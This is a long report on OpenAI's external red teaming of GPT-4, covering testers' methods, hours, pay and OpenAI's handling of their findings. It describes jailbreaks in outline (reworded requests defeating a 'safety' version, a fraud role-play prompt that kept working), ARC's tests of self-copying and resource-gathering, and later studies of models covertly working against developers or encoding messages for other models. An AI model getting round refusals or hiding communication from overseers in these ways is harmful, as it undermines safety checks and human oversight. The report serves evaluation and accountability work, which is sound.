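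In the dental case, Labenz described in text a blob of material that a dentist had stuck on the back of one of his teeth years earlier, hoping that pressure from his tongue would realign the tooth. The model answered that none of the possible explanations sounded like standard practice, and mentioned that dentists often harden one such material with ultraviolet light. Labenz then remembered that his dentist had done this. The model's advice on removal matched what a second dentist had done, except that it included an anaesthetic, which Labenz hadn't been given.

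He called the model "human-level, but not human-like", and introduced the episode by saying that such systems were approaching expert-level performance in many valuable fields. Within two weeks of getting access, he had told OpenAI that the model seemed likely to transform the economy. He also tried it in less professional roles. It played pirates with an imaginary three-year-old. When he played his grandmother, it talked her through a problem with her email, and apologised when she hinted that a question had been a little insulting.

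Labenz could compare the model's advice with a real professional's, which made this a better method than asking hard questions with nothing to check the answers against. He ran dozens of such tests and says he did not cherry-pick the successes. But he knew the right answer each time, wrote the patient's lines and marked the results alone. Someone who already knows the diagnosis may well mention the details that point to it. Because each consultation had already taken place, the tests could support a claim about routine expert work but could not show whether the model could discover anything new.

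On the 80,000 Hours podcast in late 2023, Labenz cited a more systematic medical study, which tested a version of GPT-4 that could also read images on 934 difficult medical image cases. The model did better than the human respondents overall, though it missed some obvious diagnoses. Labenz thought patients should be able to use it for second opinions straight away.

His most ambitious test went much less well. The model could process only about 8,000 tokens (pieces of words) at once, enough for roughly 45 minutes of talk. To get round this, Labenz used a program, written largely by the model, that let the model split a goal into parts, hand each part to a fresh copy of itself, run code and search the web. The model understood the setup immediately but kept making small mistakes. Labenz asked it whether Queen Elizabeth II was still alive. She had just died, after the model's training data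 ended. In some runs the model found a relevant news page, then wrote code to check whether the headline contained an exact phrase such as "Queen Elizabeth dies". It didn't, so the program's answer was that she was alive. When Labenz had the model review the work, it approved the answer.

He never solved that problem. He came away thinking that even the raw model was probably safe to release, in the sense that it wasn't capable enough to get out of control. His alarm about the attack planning concerned a separate danger, which came from the user.

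Mills was testing for "learning loss", according to the list at the end of Murgia's article, which doesn't include her findings. The worry is presumably that students who let a chatbot write for them will stop learning to write. A teacher alone with the model can check whether it produces a passable essay, but measuring whether students learn less would take a study of students over months, which nobody could have done with an unreleased model.

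### Whether users can tell when it is wrong

VRAIN (2023), Hernández-Orallo and Zhou's research institute in Valencia, says that they and three other members, Yael Moros, Wout Schellaert and Cèsar Ferri, were GPT-4 red teamers. OpenAI had approached the group because of its experience in evaluating AI. They assessed what GPT-4 could do and whether users might trust it too much. The institute praised the leap in performance since GPT-3 and cautioned against over-reliance, but gave no results from the tests.

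In September 2024 all five, with one other colleague, published a paper on the same subject in *Nature*. In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues argue that newer models have become harder for people to rely on, even as they get more questions right.

The red-team work may have influenced the paper, but the published record doesn't establish that it led to it. The dates are consistent with a link. Zhou (2024), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists a red-teaming contract with OpenAI from September 2022 to March 2023, and *Nature* received the paper in June 2023. But Zhou doesn't connect the two, and the university's announcement of the paper doesn't mention red teaming. Zhou and three of the other red teamers were also already working on the question in 2022, when they presented a paper on predicting when language models will fail.

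The study is far more systematic than anything the testers reported from 2022. The researchers gave thousands of prompts to three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open model BLOOM. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and transforming information, and they ranged from easy to hard for humans. The researchers compared how often the models answered correctly, answered incorrectly or avoided the question.

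Larger models were more accurate overall, but they improved mostly on hard questions. They still made mistakes on easy ones, so there is no level of difficulty at which users can always trust the answers. The newer models were also much more likely to give a wrong answer than to avoid answering. In Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Zhou adds that, unlike people, the models did not avoid questions more often as the questions got harder.

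A model can become more accurate but less reliable. Suppose an old model gets 50 questions out of 100 right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 40. A new model answers all 100 and gets 75 right. One in four of its answers is wrong, compared with one in six for the old model, and the user cannot tell which answers are wrong. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not fix this, because a question may be harmless but too hard for the model.

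People were poor at catching the errors. The study asked participants to judge whether answers were correct, and SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that they were wrong about 10 per cent of the time on easy questions and 40 per cent on hard ones. Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) that the participants were not experts. Experts might do better in their own fields, though White was fooled for a month in his, and most people who ask a chatbot a question are not experts in the subject.

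Other researchers who commented for Science Media Centre Spain praised the study but questioned how widely its findings apply. Andreas Kaltenbrunner objected that anagrams, addition and geography questions are particularly difficult for language models, and that few people use the models for these tasks. That weakens the case for worrying about ordinary users, though his objection doesn't cover the study's science questions. Pablo Haya pointed out that the models tested dated from 2023. He tried some of the paper's example prompts on o1-preview, a newer reasoning model, and found that it did significantly better where GPT-4 had failed.

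Zhou and colleagues also tried o1-preview and three other recent models, and reported that the same faults remained. O1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy", although "myyum" has only two m's. The researchers call their examples anecdotal, and Haya's were no more systematic. Both could easily be right, since a model can improve a lot on GPT-4 and still make obvious mistakes.

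## How much time, pay and guidance did the testers have?

The testers' limited hours help to explain why most of them came away with sample prompts and impressions, and few measured how often GPT-4 failed. Murgia reports that the experts each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model, spread over several months. OpenAI's testing before the release lasted about six months in total.

### Months on the calendar, hours at the keyboard

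Zhou had a contract from September 2022 to March 2023, Gollo started about a month before ChatGPT launched, and Labenz tested for about two months, until around the end of October. Kahn did about 10 hours of direct testing, the bottom of Murgia's range. She told Gaulkin that the work was worthwhile but not much more than an exploratory exercise, and that she had been keen to take part because it got policymakers and technologists talking.

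Ten hours is a reasonable amount of time for exploring, but short tests are much better at showing that a model can do something than at showing that it can't. A tester who gets the model to do something dangerous in the first hour has shown that that version can do it, while one who fails for ten hours may just not have found the right prompt.

Spreading the work over months still helped. White took about a month to discover that the model's nerve gas procedures were wrong. After about three months, he connected the model to other programs and changed his mind again. Röttger could retry his old prompts after OpenAI had worked on the model. Someone who did the same number of hours in a single week would probably have missed all of this.

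### A rough total

By Murgia's figures, the 50 outside testers worked 10 to 40 hours each, or roughly 500 to 2,000 hours in total. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the team did the equivalent of three months to a year of one person's work. OpenAI recruited from thirteen fields, from nuclear risk to education. If the testers had divided their time evenly among them, each field would have had between 38 and 154 hours, or about one to four working weeks.

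Nathan Labenz writes in his November 2023 essay, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, that he worked 80 hours a week for two months, almost entirely alone. That is about 700 hours, which is more than 17 times the top of Murgia's range and, at the lower end of the estimate, more than all the other testers' hours combined.

The result also depends on the size of the team, which OpenAI put at more than 50 and Labenz at about 30. The table counts Labenz separately and assumes 10 to 40 hours for everyone else. Labenz said that only half of the 30 were engaged, and the last row assumes that the other half did nothing.

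| Size of team | Everyone except Labenz | With Labenz's 700 hours | Labenz's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people | 490 to 1,960 hours | 1,190 to 2,660 hours | 26 to 59% |
| 30 people | 290 to 1,160 hours | 990 to 1,860 hours | 38 to 71% |
| 15 active people | 140 to 560 hours | 840 to 1,260 hours | 56 to 83% |

These rough numbers assume that the range of 10 to 40 hours also holds for the people Murgia didn't interview. She doesn't give a source for the range, and it can't be true of every tester if the account of Labenz, one of her interviewees, is right. People who were willing to talk to a reporter may also have worked more than the rest, which would make the estimate too high. But the estimate probably leaves out most of the work of the Alignment Research Center's staff, and perhaps that of OpenAI's contract security specialists.

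It also depends on Labenz's recollection being accurate. Eighty hours a week is more than 11 hours a day with no days off, though he told 80,000 Hours that he had quit everything else he was doing. Even at 50 hours a week, he would have worked more than 400 hours. He also says that for a while he wrote about half the posts in the team's channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. That is consistent with the shares in the table, but it is also his own account, and someone can write many posts without working long hours.

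If he is even roughly right, he did a large part of the outside testing, possibly most of it, as an unpaid volunteer. He would then have had more opportunity than any other tester to see how the project worked, but his experience would also have been the least typical.

### Pay

Most of the testers Murgia interviewed received about $100 an hour, according to several of them. At that rate, a tester earned between $1,000 and $4,000, and a team of 50 cost OpenAI between $50,000 and $200,000. Labenz believes OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was around $25 million to $30 million, so even $200,000 would be less than one per cent of that year's revenue.

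Labenz took no pay for his 700 hours, which would have come to $70,000 at $100 an hour. Sherwood News reports that some testers decline to be paid, but Labenz writes in his essay that nobody at OpenAI mentioned payment to him and that he never asked. He already had access to the model as a customer when he asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and OpenAI sent him an invitation to the Slack channel, so perhaps nobody there thought of him as someone they had hired.

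Labenz had heard about the $100 hourly rate and wondered whether OpenAI capped the total pay. A cap might explain why Murgia's range stops at a round 40 hours. The range would then cover only the hours OpenAI paid for, and some testers could have worked much longer. White, for example, built software to connect the model to several chemistry tools, which could easily take more than a week. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the totals above are too low.

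Relying on volunteers would have limited the team to people who could afford to work for nothing, and Labenz says he was fortunate that he could. Paying testers creates a different problem, because they then earn money from the company they are supposed to criticise. OpenAI paid Leonard Tang's company, Haize Labs, to test the later model GPT-4o. Tang told Sherwood News that third-party testers should be free of any conflict of interest.

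### What Labenz thought was missing

Labenz's main complaint was that hardly anyone seemed to be paying attention. He writes that OpenAI gave the testers little direction, coaching or feedback. He looked up his fellow testers on LinkedIn and found accomplished people, but he thought most had little or no skill at writing prompts.

That skill mattered more in 2022 than it does now. A language model produces its answer one piece at a time, and it often does better on a hard problem if it first writes out the intermediate steps, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. If a tester asks a question that takes several steps but demands a one-word answer, the model can't write out the steps and is more likely to get it wrong. Labenz says that GPT-4 wrote out its steps by default, but that other testers' prompts often prevented this. One tester reported "No improvement over GPT-3." Labenz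 was sure this was a mistake, and he would answer such reports with a better prompt. He saw very little of that kind of help from OpenAI's staff.

Bad prompting makes a model look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is. That is a reason to be cautious about the red team's negative findings. For example, OpenAI says testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances, but it doesn't say how hard they tried or how good they were at prompting.

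OpenAI also told the testers not to run benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Researchers normally use a script to put hundreds or thousands of these questions to a model and calculate a score. Labenz found the rule odd and got round it by typing in benchmark questions by hand, which gave him a decent idea of how the model compared with published results. The rule discouraged the testers from producing benchmark scores, which are the most obvious gap in their accounts. OpenAI may have wanted to keep the scores from leaking, or may have thought the work unnecessary because it was running its own measurements.

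Sherwood News quotes an email from OpenAI as the instructions to the red team, but according to Labenz's essay, this email gave him access as a customer, before he joined the red team. It was an invitation to software developers, and encouraged them not to limit themselves to existing uses and to "explore and innovate on new potential features and products". Apart from the ban on benchmarks, the main instruction he quotes from the red team itself is the one about what the "safety" version should refuse.

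Labenz remembers three or four versions of the model in two months. A GPT-4o tester told Sherwood News about five or six versions in three months, nearly the same rate, but OpenAI asked this tester, unlike Labenz, to try specific functions of each version. This suggests that the testers of 2024 had more direction, though it is only one person's experience. After ChatGPT came out, Labenz advised OpenAI to tell its testers more about its plans. He recalls OpenAI replying that it had learned a lot from the first round and would do some things differently.

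### Busy, but not rushed

Sherwood's interviewees were more positive about the process, which most of them found robust and well thought out. According to the article, the work was hectic, but OpenAI did not seem to be rushing and the testers were able to carry out their tests. One "GPT-4 tester" called the staff running the programme "a bunch of very busy people trying to do infinite work." The article also quotes a GPT-4 tester who said they were too busy to think about whether there was political pressure inside the company.

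This does less to balance Labenz's account than it seems. Two of Sherwood's four interviewees were Labenz himself and Tang, and one of the other two, who were both anonymous, had worked on GPT-4o. The anonymous remarks about GPT-4 may therefore all come from one person.

They are also largely compatible with what Labenz describes. People trying to do infinite work have little time to coach anyone, and Labenz himself assumed that OpenAI's staff had many other priorities. White also remembers that nobody knew what they were doing when he started. The disagreement is over whether the result was good enough, and timing may matter here. Labenz was there near the beginning, and he later accepted that he had seen only "a slice in time". A tester who joined in January may well have found a better-organised project.

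Kahn, Röttger, Labenz and Ovadya did not complain that they had too few hours. Labenz could work as much as he liked, but he wanted more interest from OpenAI. In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*, Ovadya argues for a broader scope, which more hours of the same testing would not have provided. He wanted OpenAI to consider how the model might damage public institutions and trust, and to help build defences for them.

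### What the Alignment Research Center could not do

ARC was limited by its access to the model. It described the limits in March 2023, and OpenAI's own account mentions two of them. ARC did not have the final version, and it could not fine-tune the model (give it extra training on a particular kind of task).

Both limits weaken ARC's finding that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources. A model that fails at a task may succeed after some extra training on similar tasks, so a test without fine-tuning can miss abilities that someone else could bring out later. The final version could also handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI accepts that ARC would have to test the final version (GPT-4-launch), which the public was already using, and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably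 judge it.

### From months to days

The complaints about time came two years later and concerned other models. On 11 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, testers of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released, might get less than a week. "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important," said a person who knew how OpenAI was testing o3.

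The *Financial Times* contrasted this with the six months for GPT-4. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. It seems that a test lasting a few days would have missed them.

But the comparison is between the calendar length of one project and the working time of another. A GPT-4 tester who spread 40 hours evenly over six months would have worked about an hour and a half a week. After two months, that comes to about 13 hours, which a full-time tester would reach on the second day. An evaluator with a week to test o3 could have worked as many hours as most of the GPT-4 experts did in total.

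Even so, a week may not have been enough. White, for example, discovered what the model could do with tools late, after he found the plain model disappointing and changed his approach. A tester with only a few days would have had to think of using tools almost immediately. The reports don't identify the capabilities the *Financial Times*'s source had in mind, which may have been quite different. Still, some of them could plausibly have taken weeks to find for reasons that had little to do with hours worked.

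The rush may also have started before 2025. Windows Central cites an earlier report that OpenAI left its safety team little time to test GPT-4o in 2024, and sent launch party invitations before the team had run its tests. Yet Sherwood's GPT-4o tester had three months. Both could be true, because outside testers can spend months on early versions while staff get only days for the last checks before launch.

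### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient by automating part of it. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

Automation is a good way to make up for lost testing hours. A program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, far more than 50 people could type. But somebody has to decide what the program should ask. OpenAI says the experts' work on GPT-4 helped it choose which automatic tests to build. A test written in October 2022 for false nerve gas recipes would not have covered a model that searches suppliers' catalogues, because White had not yet tried that. So automation works best for risks that people have already found, and the red team's job was to find new ones.

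The newspaper's sources made two further criticisms, both of which recall ARC's difficulties. They said OpenAI had promised to fine-tune its models to see how far someone could misuse them, for instance to develop biological weapons, but had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that there is no agreed standard for such tests, and that it follows best practice and documents what it does. The sources also said evaluators often worked on checkpoints, which are intermediate versions saved during development. A former member of the technical staff called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. If so, the evaluators were better placed than ARC had been with GPT-4.

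Outsiders could do little to check these assurances. In City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, points out that no law required the companies to tell the public what their models could do.

### Four months inside the company

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to much longer tests by four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose researchers will examine its models during training and internal use. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. If all six work full-time, that comes to more than 4,000 hours, at least twice the estimated total for the 50 experts of 2022, excluding Labenz. Apollo will study only whether the models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI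 would notice.

The new assessors also have far more access. Labenz could not find out whether OpenAI had a plan for controlling the model he was testing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the new assessors can get checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible. METR can choose what to investigate in one of its two assessments.

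Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026) reports that Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, and that OpenAI chooses which of its employees Apollo's researchers may talk to. OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though Apollo says OpenAI has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

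We also can't tell from the four months how long outsiders will get with a finished model. The *Financial Times*'s sources had complained about the reviews that usually take place shortly before a release, and the new assessments are meant to go beyond those.

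## What did OpenAI do with the testers' reports?

Several testers saw GPT-4 become safer while they worked on it, and some of them thought OpenAI had listened. But the "safety" version failed within minutes when Labenz tested it, and he says a prompt he had reported as a problem still worked on the public product months after the release. The testers were judging different versions and different kinds of failure, which explains much of the disagreement. It is harder to find out what OpenAI did with any particular report.

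### What the testers saw change

Röttger had the most direct evidence, because the model later refused prompts that he had reported. He could see that the answers had changed, but not why. OpenAI was training the model to refuse whole categories of request, so the model would probably have learned to refuse to write an Al-Qaeda recruitment message even if Röttger had never reported one.

Murgia reports that Kahn and other security testers found the model's answers considerably safer over time. Kahn worked mostly on a version without the safety training, so she must have had little time with the safer ones. Sap praised the removal of overt toxicity, which is only one part of what he tested.

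Murgia goes further than any tester she quotes when she writes that the alarming findings, including White's, allowed OpenAI to "ensure such results would not appear" after the release. She gives no source for this, and White later said that the safety measures of late 2022 had no effect once the model was using tools. OpenAI claims less in the system card, where it writes that it reduced the risk in many of the areas the experts had identified, but that "many risks still remain". Gaulkin points out that OpenAI says it reduced the risk on weapons but gives no details.

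Most of the four testers who spoke to Sherwood News agreed that OpenAI had listened to their feedback and made changes to address the problems they found. Two of the four had worked on GPT-4o, so if "most" means three, one or two of those three were talking about GPT-4. Labenz was one of the four, but Sherwood doesn't say whether he agreed. He did describe GPT-4-early fairly forgivingly to the reporter, comparing it to a car without seat belts, which is needlessly dangerous but which nobody puts on the road.

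### The "safety" version

Labenz tested the "safety" version, which was supposed to refuse all unsafe requests. In the account that 80,000 Hours republished, he says it refused when he asked outright how to kill as many people as possible, a question GPT-4-early had answered immediately. But within minutes, he says, he found that trivial changes to the wording brought back the old behaviour. He used no technique he would call advanced, and says that everything he tried beyond the most naive request worked.

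When he reported the failures, OpenAI's staff asked him to double-check that he was using the new model, then told him they couldn't reproduce the problem. He replied that he had a thousand screenshots, presumably an exaggeration.

There are innocent explanations for this. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next. The staff may also have used a slightly different version of the model or different settings. But if nearly everything Labenz tried worked, chance is a poor explanation unless the staff tried only once or twice. That is quite possible, given how busy they were, but it would also support his complaint that OpenAI wasn't paying enough attention to the testers' work.

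The failure is weak evidence about the safety of GPT-4-launch, which came more than four months later. In their paper on external red teaming, Ahmad and colleagues warn that a model with only some of its safety measures in place does not show how safe the finished product will be. Still, testers get an unfinished version so that they can find such failures before release.

On the day ChatGPT came out, about a month after his testing ended, Labenz ran his old prompts on it. People were already finding ways around ChatGPT's refusals, but Labenz thought the refusals were far better than those of the "safety" version because getting past them took some effort and creativity. He wrote to OpenAI that he was very glad about the improvement, and OpenAI replied that there was a lot more to come.

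This was a fairly good comparison, since the same person used the same prompts on both. But ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, so the test showed that OpenAI's methods worked reasonably well on a weaker model and left open whether they would work on GPT-4.

### GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch compared

The paired answers in the system card offer a partial check, but OpenAI picked them by hand, and the answers can vary from one attempt to the next. The table describes six of the pairs, including one that OpenAI published alongside the card.

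| Request | GPT-4-early | GPT-4-launch |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to kill the most people with one dollar | Offers ideas | Refuses |
| How to hide self-harm from other people | Answers | Declines and suggests talking to someone |
| Jokes about a disabled Muslim man | Writes them | Refuses and offers friendlier jokes |
| An antisemitic message that Twitter would not remove | Suggests euphemisms | Writes a sentence expressing dislike of Jews |
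| A program that scores attractiveness by race and gender | Explains how to write one | Explains how to write one, with a caveat |
| Where to find cheap cigarettes | Refuses | Lists some options |

The first three pairs support the testers who saw progress, and so does the last, where GPT-4-early wrongly refused. But GPT-4-launch fails on the antisemitic message, and in the attractiveness example it gives the user what they asked for with a mild warning. OpenAI deserves some credit for printing these examples. It even criticises its own improvement on the jokes, commenting that assuming offensiveness "can itself be offensive".

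OpenAI also reports that the released GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content, and that it followed OpenAI's policy on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, 29 per cent more often. On a public set of prompts designed to draw out toxic text, OpenAI found that GPT-4 produced it 0.73 per cent of the time, compared with 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5.

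These are big improvements, but all three figures compare GPT-4 with an older product. None compares GPT-4-launch with GPT-4-early, so they don't measure how much safer GPT-4 became while the red team was reporting on it. That gain was presumably larger than 82 per cent, since GPT-4-early answered almost anything, but OpenAI gives no number.

The 82 per cent reduction is also relative. If GPT-3.5 had answered 50 out of 100 forbidden requests, GPT-4 would still have answered nine. With millions of users, that would still mean many harmful answers. OpenAI accepts that users can still get round GPT-4-launch's refusals, and gives examples in the system card.

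OpenAI does report one score for GPT-4 before and after its work on hallucinations. On a test of questions that invite popular misconceptions, accuracy rose from about 30 per cent for "an earlier version" to about 60 per cent. OpenAI doesn't say which version that was, and the test measures truthfulness, which has little to do with refusing dangerous requests.

### What happened to the testers' prompts

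OpenAI says it used prompts written by the red team in its refusal training, adding them to a much larger collection that came mostly from users who had consented. It then trained GPT-4 on these prompts with an extra source of reward. A separate copy of GPT-4 used written rules to classify each answer, for example as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe and helpful answer. The model being trained was rewarded for refusing the harmful requests in the proper style.

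Training only on harmful requests would have taught the model to refuse too much. OpenAI therefore had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones as similar as possible to the originals, and checked that GPT-4 did not refuse the harmless versions. It also hired people to try to get round the refusals and trained the model on their rankings of its answers.

So the testers' work did go into the model. This also means Röttger's repeated prompts were a fairly easy test, since OpenAI may have trained the model on those same prompts.

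A diagram in OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) helps explain why the testers disagreed. It separates an issue, such as hate speech, from individual examples of it and from the attacks people use to produce it. Röttger saw that the model now refused particular examples. Kahn and Sap saw less of certain issues overall. Labenz tried attacks, and the "safety" version could fail against all of his attacks even if it refused every plain example.

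By 2024 OpenAI was working on this weakness with automated testing. It trained one model to attack another, and rewarded the attacking model both for succeeding and for using attacks that differed from its earlier ones. OpenAI says earlier automated testers tended to repeat known attacks or invent new ones that didn't work.

### Why a refusal does not settle the matter

Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests but doesn't remove what it learned earlier from its training text. OpenAI writes in the system card that these underlying abilities "remain latent". So when Kahn says that the answers became safer, she is describing the version of the model that OpenAI released. John Burden, the Cambridge researcher, told Gaulkin that if the version without the safety training ever leaked, "all bets are off", because anyone with enough resources could train it further for harmful purposes.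 A Meta language model had leaked the month before.

Refusals also don't help with some of the problems the testers reported, such as the stereotypes that Pakzad still found in later versions. A stereotype can appear in the answer to an ordinary question, which the model has no reason to refuse. OpenAI admits in the card that GPT-4-launch still reinforces social biases, and that refusal training can't fix problems such as uneven performance between groups. Such training can even make them worse, for example if the model refuses to insult one group but agrees to insult another.

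Language may also have mattered. OpenAI says it designed, built and tested its safety measures mostly in English and from an American point of view, and had not tested them thoroughly in other languages. Murgia doesn't say whether Pakzad found the later stereotypes in English or in Farsi, but a tester working partly in Farsi would have had less reason to be impressed than Sap did.

The testers also had access at different times. Labenz later thought that OpenAI was still trying out different degrees of safety training while he was testing. Anyone who tested in early 2023 would have seen a model that OpenAI had worked on for several more months. Labenz, Röttger, Kahn, Sap and Pakzad could therefore all have reported honestly and still disagreed about whether OpenAI was doing enough.

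### A prompt that kept working

None of this explains the case of Labenz's fraud prompt, in which he told the model to play a criminal who wins a person's trust to get their personal information. He deliberately made the criminal purpose obvious so that there could be no doubt that the model should refuse. GPT-4-early complied, and Labenz submitted the example to OpenAI in the format the company had asked for.

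Labenz then reran the same prompt each time OpenAI updated GPT-4. By his account, the launch version complied in March 2023, and so did the June version. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released that November, refused the most blatant form of the request but complied with a less obvious one. He says he emailed OpenAI after every update, and that each time it thanked him and said it would add his report to the pile. He gave this account in an episode of The Cognitive Revolution recorded on 21 November 2023, so it doesn't cover later versions.

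One prompt can't show how often GPT-4 helped with fraud, and Labenz says that by late 2023 the model refused some of the most flagrant requests pretty reliably. But unlike his tests of the "safety" version, this one was of the product the public was using. OpenAI had told Murgia that it trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests before the launch. If Labenz is right, that training missed an undisguised example that one of OpenAI's own testers had already given the company.

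OpenAI knew about the general risk, because it reports in the system card that a tester used GPT-4 to draft deceptive emails to a company's employees. Labenz concluded that nobody had turned his prompt into a test that the model had to pass. Software companies often do this with bug reports. They write an automatic check for the fault and run it on every new version to see whether the fault remains.

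He may be right, but OpenAI could also have had such a test, seen the model fail it and released the model anyway. Labenz pointed out that by November 2023 anyone could download other models that would do the same thing, and he suspected that OpenAI takes such alternatives into account. The company may also have relied on catching offenders. It says in the system card that it uses automated systems and human reviewers to detect misuse, and that it can warn, suspend or ban users who repeatedly break the rules. Labenz once asked whether OpenAI had anything that would detect this kind of fraud on a large scale, and got no answer.

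He had kept quiet about the prompt for a year, partly to avoid giving criminals ideas. He also admits that he didn't want to damage his company's relationship with OpenAI, which features the company, Waymark, on its website. The risk to that relationship makes it less likely that he told the story for his own advantage. It also suggests that other testers who did business with OpenAI might have kept similar complaints to themselves.

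### Can a tester trace a finding to a decision?

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI is supposed to handle a report. Testers usually record the prompt, the model's answer, the type of problem and how serious they think it is. After testing, OpenAI's staff decide whether an existing policy covers each example and, if so, whether the answer breaks it. If no policy applies, they consider writing a new one or changing how the model should behave. They can then develop the best prompts into an automated test to run on later models.

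Labenz's fraud prompt looks like a good candidate for this process, so either the process worked differently in 2022 or the prompt was dropped at some point. Ahmad and her co-authors, whose paper came out two years later, describe turning prompts into tests as a way to get the most out of red teaming, but they don't promise to do it with every report.

Ahmad and colleagues give one specific example from GPT-4. Testers found that the model could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which turns data into a string of ordinary characters. This led OpenAI to study whether a model could encrypt or compress a message so that another model could read it. Ahmad and colleagues don't name the testers, give the results of the research, or say whether it affected the release.

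OpenAI gives another example in the main part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. It says it collected extra training data to make GPT-4 better at refusing requests for help making dangerous chemicals, and it prints an expert's prompt that GPT-4-early answered and the released model refused. OpenAI doesn't name this expert either.

The 2024 paper describes more clearly how OpenAI responded to a problem testers found in a later model, GPT-4o. They noticed that it sometimes began speaking in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI used their data to build safeguards, along with tests that detect when the model departs from its preset voices.

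The closest thing to published outside advice on the decision to release GPT-4 came from expert forecasters, a separate group from the testers. OpenAI asked them how different ways of launching the model might affect the race between AI companies. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the competitive pressure, and that a quieter launch than GPT-3's would too. OpenAI published these predictions in the system card but didn't explain how much weight it gave them.

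The testers had little chance of learning what OpenAI did with their reports. Ahmad and colleagues list four steps in a testing campaign: choosing the testers, choosing the versions they will use, giving them instructions and tools, and turning their results into evaluations. The list does not include telling the testers what became of their findings. According to OpenAI's shorter summary of the paper, the instructions may describe "existing or planned safeguards". But when Labenz asked in 2022 how OpenAI planned to control the model, its staff told him that this was outside the programme's scope.

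OpenAI may have had good reasons for this. Its plans were commercially sensitive, and the reports had to go through staff who were already overworked. But testers had to infer the company's response from the model's behaviour. Röttger came closest to tracing a result, but he could show only that a refusal had followed his report. Neither he nor Kahn, Sap, Pakzad or Labenz has publicly shown that a policy, a delay or a withheld feature resulted from something they found.

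Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming should go together with "externally specified thresholds and practices for accountability of discovered risks". Such a threshold might bar a company from releasing a model that helps with fraud in more than a certain share of attempts. The GPT-4 testers could then have checked their findings against a published rule. Without one, OpenAI decided for itself which of their reports were serious enough to act on.

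## What did Nathan Labenz tell OpenAI's board, and what followed?

Labenz wanted to know what standard GPT-4 had to meet before OpenAI released it. When the staff running the red team wouldn't tell him, he took his worries to a board member of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. Soon afterwards he lost his place on the team. He kept this part of the story private for a year, then told it in November 2023 in an essay and an episode of his podcast. Almost everything known about it comes from him. He hasn't named the other people involved and has said he probably never will.

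### What he asked and what OpenAI answered

Labenz's doubts began before he joined the red team. In a customer interview, an OpenAI employee asked him whether the new model might be useful for knowledge work. Labenz replied that he already preferred it to going to the doctor, and that such questions didn't reflect how strong the model was. In the recording that 80,000 Hours republished, he says the employee answered that earlier models had also excited OpenAI but hadn't caught on as expected.

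Steven Adler, who led the work on deploying GPT-4 until OpenAI approved the first early uses, gave Labenz a fuller explanation in 2025, in the Cognitive Revolution episode *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*. OpenAI's staff first used GPT-4 as a base model, which was so hard to direct that some of them wondered whether building bigger models had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Adler was "blown away" only by the later version that followed instructions. Some of what Labenz took for a lack of urgency may therefore have been honest doubt about how good the model was.

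While on the red team, Labenz asked OpenAI staff whether the company would release the model as it stood. They said no, and that the release was some way off. When he asked for a timeline, they had none. He asked whether OpenAI had set conditions for how well it had to control the model before launch, and they said they couldn't share that. Then he asked about the next model, since OpenAI seemed to produce one about every 18 months. They said that they had a plan but couldn't describe it, and that he should trust them.

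After the "safety" version failed, Labenz pressed OpenAI's staff harder for some reason to believe that the company's control over its models was keeping up with their power. He didn't want to know how OpenAI had trained the model or how big it was, and he told The Cognitive Revolution in March 2023 that he thought the company had good reason to keep such things secret. The staff were friendly and professional, he says, but still wouldn't answer.

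Labenz warned the OpenAI staff that they were putting him in an uncomfortable position and that he felt he had to tell someone beyond them. By his own account, he hadn't yet decided whether that meant someone inside or outside the company. The staff neither encouraged nor forbade him. He paraphrases their reply as "You got to do what you got to do."

### His argument about control and ability

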